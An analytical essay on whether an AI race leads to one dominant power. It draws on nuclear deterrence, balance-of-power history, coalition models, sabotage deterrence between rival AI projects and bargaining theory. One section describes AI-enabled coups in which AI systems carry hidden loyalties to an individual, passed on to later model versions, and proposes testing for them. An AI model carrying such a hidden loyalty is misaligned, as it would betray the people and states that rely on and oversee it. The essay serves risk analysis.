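As AI improves on both sides, the defender becomes less safe until each side finds half of the flaws. The defender is safer than at the start only once each side finds more than 99%. The time before defenders reach that level could be dangerous even if AI eventually favours defence. Getting the best AI before attackers do would help defenders through this period, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automated repair of flaws partly for this reason. The calculation doesn't account for the time repairs can take, or for the fact that one flaw rarely lets an attacker disable a whole institution.

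The balance between attack and defense also differs by type of weapon. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a successful cyberattack can spread to thousands of targets. Missiles, ships and drones have to be built one by one, so the balance there depends more on how much it costs to stop each additional weapon. That cost is central to whether AI could make a nuclear arsenal useless.

### Nuclear retaliation

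During the Cold War, each superpower could expect the other to destroy it if attacked. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this central to why the two never fought a total war. A state with a secure second strike can absorb a nuclear attack and still launch a devastating one in return. To remove that ability, an attacker must destroy the weapons, stop the launch orders, shoot down the missiles, or do all three.

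*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise all its opponents quickly and at little cost. One of its proponents, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, imagines robot factories that produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. But the paper's list of possible AI weapons also includes machines that make battlefield information untrustworthy, and these would help a state hide its arsenal.

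Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. They told 80,000 Hours that submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are huge and noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but a defender could jam the sensors or play recorded submarine sounds to create false targets. A submarine may carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose everything it hoped to gain.

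Trucks that carry missiles are probably more vulnerable. The United States already collects more images and signals than its analysts can process, and AI could use them to shrink the area an attacker has to search and bomb. But the owner can cover roads with netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster, and none of these requires advanced AI.

Cutting communications would not be enough either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order them to retaliate if they conclude that Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, but also the hardest to assess, because outsiders don't know what flaws those systems have. An attacker couldn't test its software on the real networks, because the test might look like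 the start of a war.

A large arsenal is hard to destroy completely for the same reason that a large group of rivals is hard to disable. Suppose a state has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 33%. To raise that to 95%, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99.95% against each. As before, a common weakness could undo this protection. For example, a new sensor that could detect submarines anywhere in the ocean would reveal all ten at once.

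In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that nuclear arsenals are safe mainly because attacking them is too expensive, and that AI could change this by the mid-2030s. Satellites with radar or lasters could look for submarines, and underwater drones could follow them. The radar satellites could also find mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could then shoot down any missiles the surviving forces launched. He also thinks that very accurate, low-yield warheads could cut the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral objection to launching one.

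Pimpale's case depends on costs. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence becomes cheap. But that is a hundredfold fall, and Pimpale predicts a fall of about tenfold, which would make the interceptor cost the same as the missile. The rival could still add cheap decoys. A leader much richer than its rival might be able to afford the defence anyway.

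Even a tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale examines two rocket companies that spend 49% to 69% of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by 70 to 80%. He gives some reason to think they could, since a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But his forecast doesn't rely on better robots, so physical work stays largely as expensive as it is now.

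The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they have different gaps between the leader and its rivals in mind. Pimpale assumes that the leader's costs fall while its rival's stay the same. If the two institutions were four months apart, the rival would soon have the same savings and could spend them on more missiles and decoys. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that a fast takeoff could change their answer if the leader improved faster than other states could adapt. Even then, they expect armed forces to absorb new technology slowly and political leaders to hesitate. No president could be sure that an AI had found every weapon, and nobody could rehearse the attack.

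Secrecy also matters. Other states would notice thousands of new satellites or a large missile defence programme, and would have years to respond, but they might not notice that an AI had learned to find their launchers in data the leader already collected. The United States had a similar advantage at times from the 1960s to the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to destroy them all at once.

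A leader might also attack without expecting to destroy the whole of an enemy's arsenal. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an arsenal is of little use, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view is more willing to attack, and its threats may be more credible even if it never does.

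Nuclear deterrence protects only some actors. Four of the seven institutions are companies without nuclear weapons, and they would depend on a state willing to risk its own cities for them. A nuclear-armed state could probably refuse to obey an actor with far better AI, at least on matters vital to the state's survival. It could less credibly threaten nuclear war over stolen software or the takeover of a foreign company. The actor with the best AI might therefore absorb most of the companies and still face two or three states that it could not safely attack.

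### Seizure from within

Someone could also take control of an actor from within. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize a state. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many coups failed because too few did. AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle.

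They describe three dangers. A head of state might replace people with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. Someone who helps build an AI might give it a secret loyalty, which later versions could inherit if the AI helped develop them. Or a few people might have sole access to an AI that excels at strategy, persuasion or hacking. The authors recommend testing AI systems for hidden loyalties and giving several parties access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no small group can use them unobserved.

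If this happened in one of the seven institutions, there would still be seven, but the new ruler might be more willing to attack the others. Suppose an attack needs the consent of a president, a legislature and a military command, and each would independently agree with a probability of 20%. The chance that all three agree is 0.8%. If one person with the same inclinations takes over all three roles, the chance rises to 20%. The real difference would probably be smaller, since the three would see the same intelligence and influence each other. But people who seize power by force may be more aggressive than those they replace. They could also act faster, because the 90 days of debate and preparation in the earlier example might shrink to a few days.

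If several states bought their military AI from the same company, someone at that company might be able to use a secret loyalty in the systems to take control of all the states' forces at once. The states would appear to be independent rivals until their systems stopped obeying them. If those systems also controlled the weapons, neither the number of states nor the size of their arsenals would protect them.

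## Whether rivals would stop a leader

A leader close to being able to disable the others might still meet organised resistance. Weaker actors sometimes ally or build up their own strength to stop a stronger one from dominating, which political scientists call balancing. According to the best-known theory of balancing, no state dominates a system of many states for long, because the others balance against any state that threatens to. If AI institutions behave the same way, a lead in research or output will tend to provoke opposition that ends the lead.

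Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, distinguish external balancing, in which states form alliances, from internal balancing, in which a state increases its own power, often by copying the leader's methods. Among the seven institutions in the imagined liftoff, three followers that pooled their chips would be balancing externally, and one that doubled its research budget would be balancing internally. An institution that joined the leader to gain an advantage over a closer rival would be bandwagoning, the term in the literature for the opposite of balancing.

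### Why followers may fail to act

Stopping the leader would benefit every follower, including those that did nothing. Suppose each dollar a follower spends on opposing the leader produces security worth $3, shared equally among six followers. The spender gets back only $0.50, so no follower spends anything, although each would be $2 better off if all six spent $1. If one large follower received 40% of the benefit, it would get back $1.20 and might act alone, even if the other five did nothing. Followers could therefore resist a leader better when one of them is much larger than the rest than when all are the same size.

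Distance has a similar effect on states. A potential conqueror's neighbours usually have the most to lose and the shortest distance to send their armies, so remote states leave them to resist it. Software reaches everyone about equally fast, so an AI leader may have no close neighbours with more reason than others to act. Each follower could then reasonably hope that another would act against the leader first.

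Rivals may also notice the danger late, or disagree about who is dangerous. Kaufman and colleagues point out that several states may be trying to dominate at once, so an alliance against one of them can help another to dominate. Even a government that sees the threat may be unable to respond, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it. With AI institutions, unreleased models make it harder for rivals to tell how far ahead the leader is.

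Waiting makes a leader harder to stop if growth is accelerating. In the earlier example, a leader that stayed four months ahead gained a growing advantage over its followers as the date *T* approached. If capabilities added up, six equal followers would together outweigh the leader until it was more than 6 times as capable as each of them, about 24 days before *T*. If disagreement and duplicated work wasted half of their combined strength, the leader would overtake them when it was 3 times as capable as each, two months before *T*. A year before *T*, when the followers could still stop it easily, the leader would be only 1.33 times as capable as each and would not look very threatening.

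Some followers may prefer to join the leader. A weak state that expects to lose can often get better terms by submitting early, and the leader can offer such terms to one rival at a time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of this. In his account, once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race, it would offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on AI. A follower that expected such an offer would have less reason to resist and might start negotiating before the race was over.

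Whether rivals unite against a leader also depends on the kind of power it has. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the last five centuries European states often allied against a land power that threatened to dominate the continent, but much less often against the leading sea power. States allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and alliances against it were fewer and smaller when naval power was more concentrated. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. An AI company that sells its models around the world looks more like a sea power than a land power. If so, its customers might help it grow, and would have reason to regret this only if it later began to act like a land power.

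A lead may also become too large for balancing to be worth attempting. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, expected other states to start balancing against the United States. *Unrest Assured* summarises the opposite view of William Wohlforth, who argued that no state would be able to challenge the United States for many decades. On his account, states balance against a power that is about to become dominant but not against one that already is. If he is right, followers in an AI race would have only a limited time to act.

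### Two powers or many

Scholars have long disagreed about whether more actors make a system more stable. In 1964 Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued that they do, because a government has limited attention and, among many powers, can't give any single rival enough to keep an arms race going. Each of seven equal actors can give every other about a sixth of its attention, but each of fifty can give only about a fiftieth. They also argued that more actors have more ways to form partnerships that cut across their quarrels, so governments that oppose each other on trade can be allies on security.

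Waltz argued the same year that two powers are safer than many. Each knows which rival to watch and cannot rely on anyone else to counter it. Each balances mainly by building up its own strength, so losing an ally is rarely a disaster. Among many powers, governments misjudge who will side with whom, and some wait too long because they expect others to act.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Deutsch and Singer examine how hostility builds up between pairs of states, whereas Waltz examines whether anyone will respond to a threat. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) reports that more wars occur in multipolar periods, but they are more likely to be civil wars and small conflicts than wars between great powers. This evidence is hard to use, partly because scholars disagree about which periods were multipolar. For example, one analysis classifies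 1919 as unipolar, another as evenly multipolar and a third as unevenly multipolar.

Deutsch and Singer also conceded that a multipolar system would destroy itself in the long run. Imagine gamblers who keep betting against each other until one has all the money. Let the world's power consist of *P* units, and let every contest move one unit between two surviving actors, chosen at random, each of which is equally likely to win. The average number of contests before one actor has everything is

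*P*²(1 − 1/*N*)/2,

where *N* is the effective number of actors at the start, calculated from their shares as before. With 100 units, it is 2,500 contests for two equal actors, about 4,300 for seven and 4,900 for fifty. So even a huge increase in the number of actors doesn't double how many contests the system survives, and fifty actors would probably get through their contests faster than two.

A slight tendency to balance has a much larger effect. Suppose two blocs start with 50 units each, and whichever is ahead has a slightly more or less than even chance of winning the next contest.

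| Chance that the bloc ahead wins each contest | Average number of contests until it has everything |
|---|---|
| 45% | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 2,500 |
| 55% | 450 |

The 45% figure represents a world in which gains provoke slightly more resistance than they are worth, and the 55% figure represents one in which each gain makes the next slightly easier. Captured farmland made further gains easier for many ancient empires. Captured chips might do the same for an AI institution, which could be using them to train its next model within days.

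### A coalition that holds together after it wins

An alliance that defeats the leader may then turn on its own members. Weaker rivals who expect this may refuse to join, and the leader survives. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, describes when members can trust such an alliance to hold.

In a simple example, four actors have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and any group with more than half of the total power can remove the others. The total is 22, so the strongest actor needs a partner. But anyone who helped it would regret it, because the strongest actor would have more than half of the power in any smaller group it formed, and would remove its partners next.

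The three weaker actors, with power 3, 4 and 5, have 12 between them, which is enough to remove the strongest. Any two of them could then remove the third, because they would have more than half of the remaining power. But once only two were left, the stronger would remove the weaker for the same reason. Actor 3 therefore refuses to join either 4 or 5 against the other, and 4 refuses to join 5 against 3. No pair forms, so the three stay together.

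Small changes can reverse the result.

| Powers | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | The three can remove the strongest and are then safe from each other |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | The strongest has more than half of the total |
| 3, 4, 8, 10 | 3, 8, 10 | An alliance of 3, 4 and 8 would leave 8 in charge, so 3 and 4 won't join it |
| 7, 5, 10 | All three | Any pair would leave its weaker member exposed |

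In the third row, actor 5 has grown to 8, which saves the strongest actor because the weaker ones become afraid of their own ally. In the last row, 3 and 4 have merged into a single actor of 7, which also saves the strongest. Trying to contain a leader by building up one challenger, or by encouraging small rivals to merge, might therefore protect the leader instead.

In the model, the seven institutions are safe from each other if they have nearly equal power. Three such actors are also safe, but four are not, because three can expel the fourth and then hold together. Groups of five and six shrink to three in the same way. Expelling anyone from a group of seven takes a majority of at least four, but any remaining group of four, five or six would later shrink to three. Those who would be expelled later refuse to join, which leaves too few to form a majority. The next safe sizes are 15 and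 31, so fifty equal actors would expel 19. If one of the seven failed, the remaining six would no longer be safe, even though none of them had become stronger.

These results depend on strong assumptions. An actor proposes a coalition, its members vote, and the proposal passes if those in favour hold more than half of the total power of the actors still in the game. Everyone knows everyone's power and looks several steps ahead. Removing an actor always succeeds, uses no resources and is permanent. Promises are not binding, which protects the third member. If 3 and 4 could make a binding promise to each other, they could safely expel 5 after the defeat of the strongest.

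The model also leaves each actor's power unchanged after a victory, whereas real victors take spoils. Suppose actors with 3, 4 and 5 units of power removed the strongest, which had 10. If the actor with 5 took 8 of those units, it would have 13 to the others' combined 9 at most, and could remove them both. The allies would therefore have to agree in advance on who gets the leader's data centres, or destroy them.

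According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, when one of three powers suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to seize what it has. The paper examines three cases, one from the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and two from East Asia in the third and sixth centuries AD. The coalition model gives a similar result. In a group whose members have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, if the strongest collapsed to 0.5, the member with 4 would have more than half of the remaining strength and could remove both others. A trio that is safe while all its members are strong can therefore become unsafe within days if one of them has an accident.

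### The record of earlier state systems

Most evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe, where the theory originated. Kaufman and colleagues tested the theory elsewhere, with eight case studies ranging from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century AD. The cases include ancient Greece, Rome, India and China, and the Americas before and after Columbus. For each case, they asked whether states had tried to balance against a rising power and whether the system had stayed balanced. They wrote that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". The contributors also published their findings in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007).

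Hegemony in these studies means effective control over other states' foreign policy, and a system counts as mainly hierarchical if one state dominates most of it. Rome's system counts, even though the Parthian Empire remained independent on its border. An AI leader in Rome's position would be very powerful but would not yet have made the world unipolar, since at least one rival could refuse to obey. The record is therefore better evidence that balancing often fails than that one actor ends up in control of everyone.

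Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and similarly concluded that they give strong reasons to doubt that a balance is the normal condition of international relations, though a weaker version of the theory might survive. The Stimson Center, by contrast, calls multipolarity by far the most common system in history. The two views conflict partly because the Center defines multipolarity to include systems in which a few states clearly lead the rest. It also counts China's Warring States as multipolar, although that system ended when one state conquered the others.

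Qin's conquest of its rivals is the best-documented case of closely matched states failing to balance against one of their own. Qin was one of seven main powers in ancient China and had absorbed the other six by 221 BC. The political scientist Victoria Hui compared this period with early modern Europe in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) to explain why only China was unified.

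Her explanation has two parts. First, Qin reformed its government to draw far more soldiers and taxes from its population. Its rivals had made similar reforms, but Qin's went further. European kings more often hired mercenaries, borrowed from bankers and sold public offices, which raised armies quickly but weakened their states over time. Second, Qin was better at dividing its enemies. It bribed ministers in rival courts, offered separate deals to members of hostile alliances, and attacked states whose allies had deserted them. European rulers also tried to divide their enemies, but their own states were seldom strong enough to then conquer them.

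Europe also had help from outside, as new powers such as Russia and the United States entered the system and joined the struggle against the strongest state at its core. Kaufman and colleagues note that an empire's expansion can create such opponents, because tribes on its border may form states in response to its pressure. A system that already covers the whole world can't gain members from outside, though new institutions founded within it might have the same effect.

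Simulations let researchers run such histories many times. In 1977 Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka published one in which 98 states compared their strength with their neighbours', formed alliances and fought for territory. One state often absorbed all the rest, but in other runs several survived. Alliances thus did not reliably preserve a balance, even though every state pursued its own power as the theory assumes.

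Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Polarity* (1994) used a related simulation and found that defensive alliances and conditions that favour defence, which the theory expects to protect small states, could make dominance by one state more likely. A plausible reason is that when conquest is easy, several large states grow at about the same time and check each other, whereas when it is hard, most states stay small and the first to expand may face no rival its own size. If so, strong cyber defences could protect the seven institutions from each other today, but the first to learn how to overcome those defences could then have no rival of equal strength.

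### Institutions that form and merge faster than states

New states rarely form, but a few hundred people with enough money can found an AI developer, so competition among developers is harder to eliminate permanently than competition among states. Suppose each actor has a 10% chance a year of losing its independence, and founders create an average of 0.7 new ones a year. In the long run there will be seven actors on average, because seven actors lose an average of 0.7 a year. There will be fewer than two only about 0.7% of the time. If founders created only 0.2 a year, the average would be two, and there would be fewer than two about 41% of the time.

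The rate of founding therefore matters as much as the rate of takeover, and a leader might be able to reduce it. A newcomer needs chips, and a handful of companies own most of them. A government could require licences, or a leader could buy every promising start-up. If the leading models kept getting more expensive to build, many new developers might appear without any of them becoming a rival.

AI developers can also copy a leader faster than Qin's rivals could. To match Qin, those kingdoms would have had to rebuild their armies, taxes and courts, which could take decades and threatened their own nobles. An AI developer can adopt a published training method in weeks if it has the hardware. Internal balancing should therefore work better among AI developers than it did among ancient kingdoms, at least while the leader's methods leak.

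But companies are also easier to absorb than states. A conqueror has to defeat a state's army and then govern people who may think of themselves as a separate nation. Kaufman and colleagues count such local loyalties among the forces that keep empires small. Someone buying a company needs the consent of its owners and regulators. Its staff may leave, as researchers often do, but the buyer keeps its chips and model weights. An alliance of companies is therefore more fragile than an alliance of states, because the leader can buy one of its members.

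Kaufman and colleagues also find that systems can change quickly when rulers discover better ways to govern at a distance, because each empire can then expand to the new limit. Advanced AI could make large organisations much easier to coordinate, and might be the largest such discovery yet. It would help every large actor at once, so which benefited most would depend on how evenly it spread.

The rate at which ancient states consolidated is therefore a weak guide to how often AI institutions will. Faster copying and faster founding of new institutions favour a lasting balance, while faster mergers and better administration favour concentration, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger for AI. The reasons balancing fails, mainly that rivals are tempted to leave it to others and that the leader can buy off its opponents one by one, do not depend on armies or farmland, so they should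 apply to AI institutions almost unchanged.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might instead threaten to damage the leader's AI before it was ready. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that no major state would wait while a rival built a superintelligence, because the rival would either lose control of it and endanger everyone or keep control and gain power over everyone else. Each state should therefore expect the others to disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance, which should deter it from trying.

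Rivals trying to stop a leader would begin with espionage. They could then sabotage its project covertly, by altering its training data or making its chips fail more often. From there they could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then to missile or bomb attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They cite Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme, as a precedent for covert sabotage.

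They also argue that the leader could not protect itself. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. One deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and cost up to several hundred billion dollars in total. Insiders and hackers could still reach it, and rivals could attack it during construction.

If this is right, MAIM eases the free-rider problem, because an ordinary alliance may need most of the followers, while a single competent saboteur could stop a leader. Each follower would still prefer someone else to do it, because the leader might retaliate. Suppose the harm to a follower from carrying out the sabotage is half the benefit each follower gets from it, and the followers decide independently. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that nobody acts is 25% with two followers, 44% with six and 49% with forty-nine. With more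 followers, each becomes so much less likely to act that the leader is slightly safer. A follower that cared much more than the others, or feared retaliation less, would make the threat more credible.

Detection is the most obvious difficulty. A nuclear test shakes the ground, but an institution can improve its algorithms without building anything a satellite could see. Suppose spies have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project. They have a 72% chance of discovering a project that lasts twelve months, but only a 19% chance if it lasts two. If AI speeds up breakthroughs while spying still depends on human sources, rivals' threat to stop a leader weakens when it matters most. Hendrycks and colleagues think espionage is easy at present. They write that one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies' projects. Companies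 could fix that weakness if they took spying seriously.

It is also unclear which projects should provoke an attack, because the same data centre can serve customers in the morning and train a more capable model at night. A leader can advance in steps too small to justify a response. If rivals would punish a 50% increase in capability but not a 10% increase, five 10% increases in a row would raise capability by 61%. A very low threshold makes mistaken attacks more likely. If each of six rivals has an independent 5% chance a year of mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and sabotaging it, the chance of at least one mistake in a year is 26%. With forty-nine rivals, it is 92%.

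Hendrycks and colleagues call thresholds, signalling and the surveillance of rival projects "wicked problems", which are open-ended and have no final technical solution. They propose that states demand inspections, backed by the threat of attack. An AI could examine a facility's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model, without revealing commercial or military secrets. They call this speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, and neither would want one that the other had built.

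Deterrence also requires the target to know that others are willing to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that this willingness must be common knowledge, but they also recommend attacks that look like ordinary training failures. Such an attack could delay a project without causing a diplomatic crisis, but it would do little to deter the next project, because the victim might blame its own engineers. A leader that suffered an ordinary failure might also blame a rival and retaliate for an attack that never happened.

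An attack would carry a greater risk of war if everyone recognised it as one. Rivals might agree on an escalation ladder and still disagree about where a particular act stood on it, particularly if a cyberattack on a power plant also cut power to a hospital. To limit the damage, Hendrycks and colleagues want large data centres built far from cities. This would make a physical attack less horrifying, but also easier for a government to order. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it, which gives some reason to expect restraint.

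Sabotage may only delay a project. A leader that keeps copies of its models elsewhere could resume an interrupted training run. If it was four months ahead of its nearest rival and the attack set it back three, it would still be a month ahead, with better security and a reason to retaliate. To hold it back for good, rivals would have to attack repeatedly or destroy enough chips to put it behind. An attack on that scale would disrupt many other customers of the leader's cloud companies, which could include the attackers.

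The threat also protects the seven institutions unequally. The two states and the alliance could threaten to bomb a data centre, but the four companies could at most threaten cyberattacks, and would risk a response from their targets' governments. A company also has no army and could be a target of every state at once. MAIM would therefore do more to preserve a balance among states than to keep all seven institutions independent.

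Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will give states an incentive to accept inspections and shared off-switches, so that AI development can continue without the constant danger of attack. A leader would have to accept those limits while still ahead, and its rivals would have to believe it would keep to them once it was further ahead.

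## Bargaining between rivals whose power is shifting

A rising power may later break the promises it makes now. Political scientists have studied this problem mostly in connection with war, where it helps explain why states fight even when both would do better with a deal.

### Why a deal should beat a fight

Suppose two of the seven institutions in the imagined liftoff want the same prize, worth 100 to each. Each has a 50% chance of winning it in a war and would lose 10 from the fighting itself, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from war. Both would prefer any division that gives each side between 40 and 60 to war, because war wastes 20 that they could have shared. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, so the puzzle is why leaders sometimes fail to reach one.

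Fearon found essentially two explanations for why rational leaders go to war. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both sides prefer to war.

To see how private information can cause a war, suppose one actor may have a secret AI that raises its chance of winning to 70%, and its rival thinks there is a 25% chance that it does. With the secret AI, the actor expects 60 from war and will refuse anything less. Without it, the actor will settle for 40. The rival could offer 60 and keep 40 for certain. If it offers only 40, it has a 75% chance of keeping 60 and a 25% chance of a war from which it expects 30 − 10 = 20, for an average of 50. Since 50 is more than 40, the rival makes the low offer and accepts a 25% risk of war.

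An actor that had the secret AI would want to say so. But an actor without it would make the same claim to get the better offer, so the rival has no reason to believe either. If the advantage comes from a flaw in the rival's networks, demonstrating the flaw to prove the claim also lets the rival repair it.

Fearon also considered stakes that can't be divided. Sole control of the first superintelligence would be an example. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that the problem with such stakes is really one of commitment. The two actors could draw lots for the prize, and the draw would be worth 50 to each, compared with 40 from a war. But the loser of the draw would have nothing, and could still expect 40 by fighting. If both could bind themselves to accept the result, it wouldn't matter that the prize was indivisible.

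### When one side's chance rises to 80%

Now suppose both sides have complete information, but one side's AI is improving faster. Next year its chance of winning a war will be 80% and the other's will be 20%. Each side would still lose 10 by fighting, and either side could reopen today's agreement next year.

If the declining actor waits, it can expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war next year, while the rising actor can expect 70. Any bargain they strike then will leave the declining actor with 10 to 30, depending on who negotiates better. If it attacks today, it can expect 40, so it attacks. The rising actor can then also expect only 40, much less than it would have received in peace.

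A promise that the rising actor could not break would prevent this. Suppose it promises the declining actor 45 permanently. The declining actor accepts, because 45 is more than 40, and the rising actor keeps 55 instead of 40. But without enforcement, the rising actor will want to reopen the deal next year, when it can get at least 70. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would like such a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state is dominant.

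War is certain in this example because the declining actor's chance of winning falls by 30 percentage points, which is more than the two sides' combined costs of war, 20 points. If the costs were 30 or more, the outcome would depend on how the declining actor expects to fare in later bargaining.

| Cost of war to each side | Declining actor's payoff from attacking now | Its payoff from waiting | Does it attack? |
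|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 | 15 to 25 | Yes |
| 10 | 40 | 10 to 30 | Yes |
| 20 | 30 | 0 to 40 | Only if it expects less than 30 later |
| 50 | 0 | 0 to 70 | No |

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the prize pays 10 a year forever, and both sides discount each following year by 10%, so the whole stream is still worth 100 today. The rising actor can hand over this year's income, which it can't take back later. But if the odds jump to 80% next year, even the full 10 isn't enough to prevent an attack. The declining actor can get at most 30 from next year on, which is worth 27 today. Adding this year's 10 gives it 37, less than the 40 from attacking.

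But suppose the same 30 points shift over six years, 5 points at a time. If the declining actor takes this year's 10, it can still fight next year with a 45% chance of winning. That option is worth 0.9 × 35 = 31.5 today. Waiting is therefore worth 41.5 in total, more than fighting now, so it waits. It faces a similar choice in each later year and waits again. Powell concludes more generally that if power shifts far and fast enough, the rising side is certain to want to break its promise, and its rival, foreseeing this, uses its strength while it still can.

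An accelerating liftoff could produce shifts of this size. In the earlier example, the follower stays four months behind, but its share of the two sides' combined capability falls from 43% to 17% in eleven months. If its chance of winning a war falls by the same amount, war is certain unless the combined costs of fighting are at least 26% of the value of the prize. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this race and claims that his two mechanisms, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

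States do not always behave as the model predicts. For example, fear of public opinion helped keep the United States from attacking the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In Fearon's and Powell's models, rising states avoid war because they gain by waiting. But Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

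A leader could also avoid being attacked by sharing the technology behind its rise. If sharing limited the leader's future chance of winning to 60%, the declining actor's chance would fall by only 10 points. The declining actor could then expect between 30 and 50 from later bargaining, so a peaceful settlement could give it more than 40. The leader could expect 50 to 70, which is better than the 40 it gets if the other side attacks first. Model weights are well suited to this because nobody can take them back once they are shared. But the leader would have to keep sharing, since its next model could create the same problem again.

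### What AI could add

Better forecasts would help with the problem of private information. If both actors trusted the same estimate of who would win, the rival in the first example wouldn't gamble on a low offer. But forecasts wouldn't solve the commitment problem and could make it worse. The declining actor attacks because it correctly predicts that its rival will pull ahead, and it would keep the peace if it didn't expect this.

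Verification can even stop the shift in power itself. Training an advanced model takes many chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could count the chips and check what they were running. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving people free to use current AI safely. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties don't trust each other.

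How quickly inspectors must detect cheating depends on how quickly a cheat could gain an advantage. Suppose a cap on training keeps two actors' odds of winning a war at 50–50, and they split a prize worth 100 evenly. One secretly breaks the cap, and its chance of winning rises by 5 percentage points a month until it reaches 80% after six months. If inspectors catch it after one month, the other side can still go to war with a 45% chance of winning. The cheat would then expect 45 from war (55 minus the 10 it loses by fighting), less than the 50 it had under the agreement. After two months it would expect 50, so the threat of war would no longer deter it. If AI sped up progress so that the whole shift took six weeks, inspectors would have two weeks to find the breach.

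A cap on computation alone would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then after two years a run at the cap could do what would have taken nine times as much computation at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better algorithms, a restriction Scher and colleagues also want. Research is harder to inspect than computation, because testing a new idea may take only a few chips, or none.

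Another possibility is for each side to hand its decision to a program that can read the other side's program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this idea in 2004 and called it program equilibrium. It can lead both sides to keep a treaty without an outside enforcer. Suppose each side gets 50 if both keep the treaty and 40 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that side gets 70 and the other gets 20. Without such programs or an enforcer, both break the treaty, because each does better by breaking it whatever the other does. Now suppose both submit the same program, which keeps the treaty if the other program is identical to it and otherwise breaks it. Both programs then keep the treaty. A side that submits any other program makes its rival's program break the treaty, and so gets at most 40. Neither side can therefore gain by changing its program alone.

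If the programs must be identical, one stray character could start a war. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld described a sturdier version. His program keeps the treaty unconditionally in a small share of cases, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would treat it and does the same. The unconditional cases eventually end the chain of simulations within simulations. Two such programs keep the treaty with each other even if different people wrote them differently, while a program that always cheats can exploit them only 5% of the time.

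The AI systems of 2026 fit this theory poorly. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can yet read as a set of instructions, and the institution that owns an AI can overrule or replace it. If the rising actor let its rival inspect an AI built to hand over 45 next year, the rival would also need to know that the AI would make the decision, rather than a general or minister.

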